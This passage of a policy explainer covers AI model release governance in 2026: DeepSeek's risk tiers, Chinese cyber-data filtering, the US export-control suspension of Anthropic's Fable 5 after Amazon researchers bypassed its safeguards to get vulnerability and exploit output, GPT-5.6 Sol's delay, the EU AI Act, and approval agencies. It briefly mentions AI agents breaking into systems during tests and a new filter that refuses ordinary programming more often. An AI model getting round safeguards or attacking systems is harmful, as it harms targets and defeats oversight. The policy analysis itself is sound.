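| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | The analysis must also show a documented margin of safety |

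At L2 the company must also consider a staged release, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026).

DeepSeek assesses publication and hosted access separately, so approval to offer a model through its website or API doesn't authorise publication of the weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). Before publishing, the company has to test the model as downloaders will get it, without the filters that protect its hosted service. This requirement is sensible but less demanding than what OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because it shows how the model will behave as published, but not what someone could turn it into with further training.

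A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek does not want a model to reach. The company's analysis draws on a framework by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with five red lines across the four areas. For each red line, DeepSeek considers where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. The margin of safety is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after precautions.

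Engineers can usually put a number on a safety margin. If a bridge can carry 40 tonnes and its owner bans vehicles over 30, the margin is 10 tonnes. There is no agreed unit for the danger that a model will help someone make a weapon. DeepSeek acknowledged that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that has only begun, according to a Bulgarian article, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Two careful experts could disagree about whether the same test results show any margin.

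The people who decide also mostly work for DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the ethics committee must have at least seven members, drawn from teams such as management, security, law and product. The committee may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. The company has to record the margin internally, so outsiders may never see the reasoning behind a release. Chinese developers have rarely published such evidence. The Bulgarian article cites the research company SemiAnalysis, which analysed 857 models from nine leading Chinese firms and found published safety test results for 3.6% of them, or about 31.

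Another weakness is that a model's level changes as other companies release models. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model in April that matches the frontier, which puts it at L3. If American companies release much better models by October, the same weights drop to L2, although they are no less dangerous. The red-line analysis still applies at L2, which limits the damage. But if another developer publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's falls to L1 and no longer needs that analysis. The policy therefore offers the least protection against a build-up of small additions to risk when another company has already published a model that is too dangerous.

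A model can also add risk without being the strongest. If a model ran on an ordinary laptop and was almost as good as the best open model, far more people could use it for harm. DeepSeek would still rate it L1 because the three levels are based only on ability, though it might identify the problem in its usual safety assessment.

### Was the policy withdrawn?

The next day, 观察者网 reported that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website. The article includes screenshots of the site's transparency page on 3 and 4 December, but no explanation from the company. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), published about two hours earlier, linked to the file and did not mention a removal. Yicai Global's article from the same day doesn't mention one either.

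Judging from the screenshots, DeepSeek probably removed the policy, but a second source or a statement from the company would help confirm this. The policy's contents are not in doubt, because several news organisations described the same three levels and users had saved copies. It is unclear whether DeepSeek still follows it. The company could have removed the text to revise it, to calm the many developers who had read it as a sign that DeepSeek might stop publishing weights, or for some unrelated reason.

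The policy did not close any particular model, and it began by restating DeepSeek's commitment to open weights. If the company released an L3 model next year, a user who had relied on the policy as a promise could cite little in it as evidence of a breach. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause after more than two years and publicly explained why.

### How Alibaba and Tencent handled their new models

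Other Chinese developers had already begun to restrict what they publish. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and Alibaba and Tencent released important models in November.

| Company and model | Plan for the weights | Cyber material in training | Who assessed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | Keep them private | Removed offensive material, kept defensive material | The company's own experts |
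| Tencent, Hy4 | Publish them later with a safety report | Kept only defensive material | The company's own specialists |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Publish them by 4 November | Removed cyber-related material, kept general coding | The company, using its own test |

Alibaba has the strongest protection of the three because it combines filtering with hosted access, so it can still act if it turns out that filtering left Qwen4-Max with too much ability. Alibaba also says it reduced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks after the main training (ABC Color, *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max*, 2026).

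However, Alibaba may have kept the weights private for reasons other than safety. Customers must pay Alibaba to use a private flagship, and the company had already kept an earlier one, Qwen3-Max, private in 2025. It still publishes smaller models, and on 4 December it released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode describes as able to handle different kinds of input and very long texts.

Tencent is relying much more on filtering because it plans to give up control of the weights. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company's specialists found no sign that Hy4 made it easier to break into software or bypass security protections. The company also concluded that the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. It is hard to establish what a model cannot do, and Tencent had not yet published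 the supporting report when it made these claims.

Once Tencent publishes the weights, anyone will be able to check the claims, but by then a mistake will be permanent. Tencent could reduce this problem by publishing the report some weeks before the weights and letting independent testers retrain the model under supervision. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, took a different precaution before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August. Ding and Anderson report that it reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, which gave them some time to make repairs.

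Government pressure probably influenced some of these decisions. In October China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Anyone abroad can download published weights, so a company that publishes a model with strong offensive abilities could break the rule. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has also said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, will be strong enough to do real harm. The draft ban gives companies a clear commercial reason to reduce cyber abilities, but a weaker one to spend money on biological safeguards.

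## What happens when governments take part in release decisions?

Four months before China proposed its ban on exporting dangerous AI tools, the United States used export rules to take two American models off the market. Congress had never required permission by law to release a general-purpose AI system, and President Trump's administration had wanted fewer rules for AI companies. Officials grew alarmed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws. By early July, Anthropic had needed the administration's agreement to put a model back on sale, and OpenAI had waited for the administration's agreement before a public launch.

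### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Much of the order concerns defence against cyberattacks. It requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate.

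The order's section on releases gave officials 60 days to create a voluntary review and a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order sets no qualifying score. It considers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

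A developer that joins the review can do three things:

- It can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
- It can work with officials to choose those partners, who would use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with partners such as power companies, though many news reports describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no interval between sharing the model with those partners and releasing it to the public. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post includes a complaint that even the 30-day version prepares the way for licensing, and that most employees of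 AI companies lack the security clearance to learn how the system works.

The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials can't use it to stop a release. Just Security argued that the administration had no choice, because a compulsory scheme would need a law from Congress and the order doesn't rely on one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if developers declined to join, if the government defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

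### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted version, to vetted users. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the findings, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

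At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable a greeting every minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm, three days after Fable's public release.

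Accounts of why this happened differ. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon usable. According to his account, described in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no details of the concern.

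Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Every model it tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. These are the company's own tests, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's work, also found no risk that other public models didn't already present. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

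The public evidence therefore suggests that the bypass added very little risk. Officials' worry on the day is easier to understand, because Anthropic had told them in April that this kind of model was unusually dangerous, and a demonstration that someone could get past Fable's safeguards might have been the first sign of a much wider failure. But they could have checked whether a weaker model would do the same thing, probably in hours rather than weeks.

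### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an article by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods and technology away from the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The firm thought officials had some factual basis for worrying about access by those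 services, but knew of no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

Lawyers disagreed about whether any export had taken place. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. This rule might well apply if Anthropic gave a foreign employee Fable's weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But ordinary users receive only the model's answers, and in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had concluded that this kind of remote software use was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

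The department could argue that access to a model is nearly as good as possession, because a competitor can send it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that this argument would probably fail, because the regulations don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program inside the United States as an export, even though people can work backwards from the program to something like its original source code.

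Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that the controlled technology is the model's output. An answer that helps someone build software for cyberattacks might count as information "necessary" for developing a controlled item. This theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is a weaker reason for banning all foreign use, because most people ask Fable about other things and the letter named the models rather than any type of answer.

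Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. The government could therefore try the same theory on another model.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day after almost three weeks offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

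Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter to recognise the bypass, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing group, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong. The new filter also interrupts ordinary programming more often. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, honest users now get more refusals in order to stop Fable from providing something that Haiku 4.5 would provide.

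Anthropic also promised to give designated officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, share the safeguards with them for testing, and tell them about significant bypasses. It will also contribute staff and computing power to joint research. Some of this continued work that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years. The company made these promises while it was trying to get its best models back, so calling them "voluntary" overstates how freely it made them.

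One proposal from the episode is a common scale for the severity of a bypass, which Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting. Anthropic admits that any score will be imperfect, but the scale could make future disputes less arbitrary because officials and companies would be arguing about the same questions. The scale has four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if a small public model could do the same.

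### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, to everyone on 26 June. After seeing the company's plans and the model's abilities, officials asked it to start with a small group. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the group as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", but news reports called them customers approved by the administration. OpenAI did not name any of the roughly 20 customers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

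OpenAI had rated Sol below its own Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not complete one on its own. OpenAI complied with the request because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". It argued that the process keeps the best tools from everyone, including defenders.

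According to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, and it did. The claim that the administration had cleared the launch comes from one unnamed source quoted by Axios, according to Geo News' *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026).

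The public waited 13 days longer than OpenAI had intended. No official had formal power to make the company wait, and the review framework did not yet exist. But the request would have been hard to refuse, because two weeks earlier the same government had caused OpenAI's main competitor to lose its two newest models overnight.

The delay gave CAISI time for more tests, which is a benefit if the tests could have changed the outcome. Nobody has published what the tests covered or whether OpenAI changed anything because of them, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay made the release safer.

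### The framework nobody outside can read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was finished but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether participating companies may still share models with other governments.

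Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who were told about a White House meeting with AI companies on 4 August. According to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, they said it asks for tests only of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. This would probably include the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but might not include those from Meta or Elon Musk's company. A developer and the White House could disagree about whether a model qualifies, because "state of the art" is vague.

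The White House's plan to vet AI models would reportedly exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*), including Chinese ones (The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). The exemption makes some practical sense. The US government can't make a company in Beijing submit a model for testing, and it wants American developers to compete with cheap Chinese models. Open models have also usually trailed closed ones by some months, so reviewers would often find a new danger in a leading closed model before it appeared in an open one.

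But the exemption covers the releases that are hardest to undo, where testing beforehand matters most. An American developer could in principle avoid review by publishing a model's weights, which would increase the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. His company would benefit if its open competitors faced the same reviews, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

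### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accuses the administration of licensing AI models in practice, though its own order disclaims doing so. The think tank argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that the steps together do, because officials decide what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. It says companies take part because they have seen what can happen if they don't. Ramkumar's reporting supports this last point. Industry executives told him it would be risky to skip the review, especially if a safety problem emerged later.

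The think tank's greater concern is favouritism. A president could let one party's campaign use a new model before an election and keep it from the other, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. These examples are hypothetical, but Anthropic had reason to worry about unequal treatment. The Pentagon had already labelled it a supply chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models, and the company was fighting the label in court. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the export directive further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

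The administration responds that companies remain free to decline. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a flexible information-sharing arrangement and said formal regulation would "strangle" innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. He has a point about speed. The FDA has been developing its approach to AI since 2019 and still has no policy for generative AI devices, while the leading AI companies now release major models every few months. A rule that specified a particular test or score could be useless by the time it took effect.

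There is also a security case for acting quickly and revealing little. If officials believed that a method of turning a public model into a hacking tool was spreading, they could hardly leave the model online for a 60-day comment period. Publishing the method would help attackers use it on Fable or adapt it to other models. Publishing the classified benchmark would let developers train their models to do well or badly on it, and would show foreign governments which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a European law professor, accepted that the directive might reflect a legitimate cybersecurity concern but thought it could equally be misguided or disproportionate.

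These are good reasons to keep test questions and attack methods secret, but they don't explain why the White House hasn't published the rest of the framework. It could tell companies who makes the decision, how long it may take, what kinds of evidence count and how to appeal without helping hackers. Urgency also justifies a short emergency suspension better than one of almost three weeks. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to create that power, with review by the courts. Anthropic took a similar position on the night its models were suspended, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

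The critics are therefore right about the effect, at least for June and July, when two companies needed official agreement before the public could use their models. The term "licensing" is less accurate in one respect, because a licensing authority has to tell applicants what they must do to pass.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for developers who put general-purpose models on the EU market. Since August 2025, they have had to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, follow a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

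The Act places extra duties on developers of models with what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the group, and the Commission can add models that used less computing. Developers of models in the group must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

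The computing used to train a model is easy to measure before the model is finished, but is only a rough guide to danger. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* notes that more efficient methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability, and that further training that takes little computing can change what a model does without taking it over the limit. The NSA's benchmark measures ability directly, which is better in principle, but outsiders can't check how accurate it is.

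In the EU, a developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and information about the architecture, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but it still has copyright and training-data duties. The exemption doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk, so a company publishing a very large open-weight model has the same duties as a company selling a closed one. The United States, by contrast, reportedly exempts open models even if they are highly capable.

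Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can contest a fine in the EU's top court.

| | US voluntary framework | US export controls, as used in June 2026 | EU AI Act |
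|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed US models with leading cyber abilities, according to press reports | Any model named in a letter | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| Published criteria | No | No | Yes |
| Approval needed before release | No, on paper | Yes, for use by foreigners, once a letter arrives | No |
| Can officials stop a release? | Not legally | Yes, if the government's reading of export law is right | Yes, within the EU |
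| Have they? | No publicly known case | Yes, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already on sale | No publicly known case |

The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so a developer can release one first and face an investigation later. Investigating after release works much better for a hosted model than for one whose weights people have already downloaded. The Act also can't make an American company keep a model available. When Anthropic turned off Fable 5, European customers also lost access, and the Commission had no power to restore it.

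### The White House Accord

Since the summer, the American government has asked companies to do more of the checking themselves. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and other large technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

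Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and then an independent outside auditor must check that these controls work, and a board committee must ensure that managers fix any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's text, which leaves open making these steps law later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move towards lighter regulation after the June order.

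The accord gives neither the auditor nor the government the power to hold back a model. If an auditor reported that a company's controls were failing, the company could still release the model while it worked on them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that same month because of its own tests, before anyone had signed the accord.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to some dates at a follow-up meeting on 3 December. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for setting up controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. The companies write those standards themselves, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a date.

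## Would an approval agency work for general-purpose AI?

The accord of September 2026 lets companies decide when to release a model. An approval agency would make that decision instead. Sam Altman himself asked US senators in May 2023 for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence.

Most people who propose such an agency have the FDA in mind. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the FDA's method approval regulation, in which a company must test its product and officials use the results to decide whether it may move to the next step. The veto makes the testing better. Officials usually set a higher bar than a company that is eager to sell, so the company runs more trials than it otherwise would. The company also wants the agency's trust because it has other products in development.

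### What supporters would borrow

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would work much like drug approval. The developer would have to show that a frontier model met a set of safety standards before releasing it widely, and would keep the licence only while it complied. A development licence would apply earlier, because thieves can steal a model before release and the company's own staff may already be using it. A developer might have to protect its weights against theft and assess the risks before a large training run. Experimental aircraft are a precedent, since they need a special certificate before anyone may test them. A deployment licence alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved.

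Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous AI work, and that it might be too heavy a burden on the models of 2023. One example they gave of a sufficiently dangerous ability was unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI has since given two models its highest rating for cyberattack risk, so the case for licensing is stronger now than when they wrote.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, went further in *Safe before sale* (2023) and recommended an approval gate for general-purpose models straight away. It interviewed 20 experts and concluded that these models could be at least as risky as the FDA's Class III devices. Developers would have to show that their models are safe, outside auditors would check the evidence, and regulators might test a model under controlled real-world conditions. Existing agencies would then review high-risk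 uses separately. After approval, companies would report incidents and near misses, and developers and hosting sites would have to restrict or retire any model that proved harmful.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. Its main lesson is that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale, when the company needs its approval. Afterwards, a large technology company can treat fines as a cost of doing business. The institute also points out that the FDA reviews drugs for both effectiveness and safety. AI companies rarely have to prove the benefits they claim, so nobody can properly weigh those benefits against the risks. People knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out, which suggests that requiring approval could produce knowledge about AI too.

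### A drug has one use

The AI Now Institute thinks FDA methods fit finished applications much better than the models underneath them, because a general-purpose model has no single outcome to measure and some of the harms that worry people most have never happened. In a trial of a blood pressure drug, by contrast, researchers can measure blood pressure and know which side effects to look for, such as liver damage. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so researchers can also estimate how often each side effect occurs.

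Carpenter and Ezell compare safety tests for AI with the stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a steep enough fall in house prices, because people tend to test for disasters they have already imagined.

An agency could avoid part of this problem by checking models only for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leaving the rest to other rules. The leading developers already run tests of this kind against their own thresholds. These tests measure danger indirectly, and the FDA also approves many drugs on indirect measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks, because waiting for survival data would take too long. Researchers can later compare tumour size with survival, but nobody can check scores on a virology test against a record of real attacks, so an agency would find it hard to know what score should count as a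 failure.

The agency would also have to decide what its approval covered. Every pill of an approved drug contains the same molecule, but customers fine-tune an AI model, connect it to other software and give it new tools. Reviewing every change would overwhelm the agency, but if it reviewed none, a company could get a low-risk version approved and let others make it dangerous.

### Accidents, recalls and foreign developers

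Aviation became safer partly because independent investigators examine crashes and publish what they find. The public learned about the grading mistake behind the 737 MAX crashes from such investigations. The US National Transportation Safety Board has investigated crashes of self-driving cars in the same way. Nothing similar exists for general-purpose AI. After an incident, the developer usually holds the records and chooses how much to release. Many harms also leave no physical evidence. For example, a patient who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never tell anyone. Without public investigations, an approval agency would keep repeating its early mistakes. Governments could create an investigating body without an approval agency, and it would be useful either way.

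No agency could recall published weights. This is a reason to check open-weight models before publication, though people sometimes cite it as a reason why FDA-style rules can't work for AI. Even in medicine, control weakens after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. A plan to approve AI models early and rely on monitoring would need much better enforcement than that.

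Foreign developers are the hardest problem. The FDA can keep an unapproved foreign drug out of American pharmacies, and insurers won't pay for it. An American AI agency could stop a Chinese company from selling access to a hosted model in the United States, but it could hardly stop Americans, or attackers anywhere, from downloading freely available model weights.

Drug regulation gives some reason to hope that countries would converge on strict rules for AI. Europe once had weaker drug rules than the United States, but it moved towards the American standard rather than weakening its rules to compete. Training a frontier model also takes so many chips that the companies renting them out may notice, which would help governments enforce an international agreement. However, foreign drug companies followed American rules because they wanted American customers, and a developer that gives its weights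 away has less to lose by ignoring such rules.

### Two ways to be wrong

An approval agency can err by approving something harmful, or by delaying or refusing something good. Thalidomide is the famous example of the first error. Doctors in many countries prescribed it to pregnant women around 1960, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. The United States escaped most of the damage because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had refused to approve the drug for sale. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective.

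The second error is harder to see, because people who die waiting for a drug rarely know it exists. Officials get blamed for harmful drugs they approve but seldom for useful ones they delay, which encourages caution. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs introduced in the US each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. New drug introductions also fell in other countries, so the law probably explains only part of the drop.

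Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to review drugs faster. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most about 56,000. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data behind this finding.

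To see how the two errors trade off for AI, suppose developers finish 100 models. Two would each cause $50 billion of harm, and each of the other 98 would bring its users $200 million of benefits a month. A review takes three months and catches 80% of dangerous models. It also wrongly refuses one safe model in 20, which makes users wait another nine months for it.

The review prevents $80 billion of expected harm (2 × 0.8 × $50 billion). Waiting costs about $59 billion (98 × 3 × $0.2 billion), and wrong refusals cost about $9 billion more, so the agency does slightly more good than harm. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes.

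| Assumption | Harm prevented | Benefits lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $80 billion | $68 billion | Gain of $12 billion |
| The review takes four months | $80 billion | $87 billion | Loss of $7 billion |
| The review catches 40% of dangerous models | $40 billion | $68 billion | Loss of $28 billion |
| Only one model is dangerous | $40 billion | $68 billion | Loss of $28 billion |
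| The agency reviews only the 20 most capable models, including both dangerous ones | $80 billion | $12 billion | Gain of $68 billion |

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But in this example, reviewing fewer models makes far more difference than shortening the review, which illustrates why Anderljung and colleagues wanted to license only the riskiest work. The calculation also assumes that refusing a model keeps its abilities out of the world. If a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model a few months later, most of the first column disappears.

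### Capture and incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The risk is high in AI because the companies employ most of the experts. An agency would have to hire from them, and its staff might hope to return to those companies. The FDA has had this problem for decades. The companies it regulates pay fees that speed up its reviews, but the fees also make it answer to them for its spending. The AI Now Institute considers this a serious weakness.

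Anderljung and colleagues suggest protections, including a waiting period before former officials may work for a company they regulated, and regular reassessment of the rules by independent experts. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the agency to have a budget like those of other safety regulators. The UK's aviation authority, for example, has more than 1,000 staff. These measures would help, though a waiting period also makes the job less attractive to the people the agency needs.

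The alternatives to an agency are open to capture too. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told California's senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies because they want the companies to keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Even without an agency, people move between AI companies and policy work. Two contributors to a November report on California's AI law from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, now work for Anthropic and OpenAI.

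Critics also fear that licensing would protect the companies that already lead the market. A large company can pay lawyers and wait for a decision, while a start-up with one product may run out of money before it gets one. Many of these critics were suspicious when Altman and Microsoft asked to be regulated.

The usual reply is that a licence would cover only frontier models, which are already so expensive to train that the fee for a review would hardly affect who can compete. That is convincing for companies that train such models from scratch, but less so for small firms that adapt open-weight models. These firms would suffer badly if every adaptation needed approval, and they would also lose out if the agency discouraged developers from publishing weights. Governments could subsidise smaller firms' costs, as Anderljung and colleagues propose, but subsidies wouldn't shorten the wait for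 approval.

### Regulating uses, or making companies pay

Regulators could control how people use the models instead of the models themselves. The FDA would examine a diagnostic product built on a general model, and a banking regulator would examine one that decides on loans. This avoids the hardest problem with approval, because each product has a specific purpose and testers know what to measure. But a criminal wouldn't seek approval before using a model to attack a hospital. These rules also wouldn't have covered AI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test.

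Liability applies after harm occurs. If courts make developers pay for the harm they cause, developers have a reason to be careful even without an approval requirement, and no official has to guess which dangers matter. California is trying this approach in its lawsuit against OpenAI over attacks by the company's agents. But victims may struggle to prove that a particular model caused their loss, especially when several companies supplied parts of the product.

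Liability also works badly for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $100 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap if insurers were willing to provide it.

### Audits and licensed verifiers

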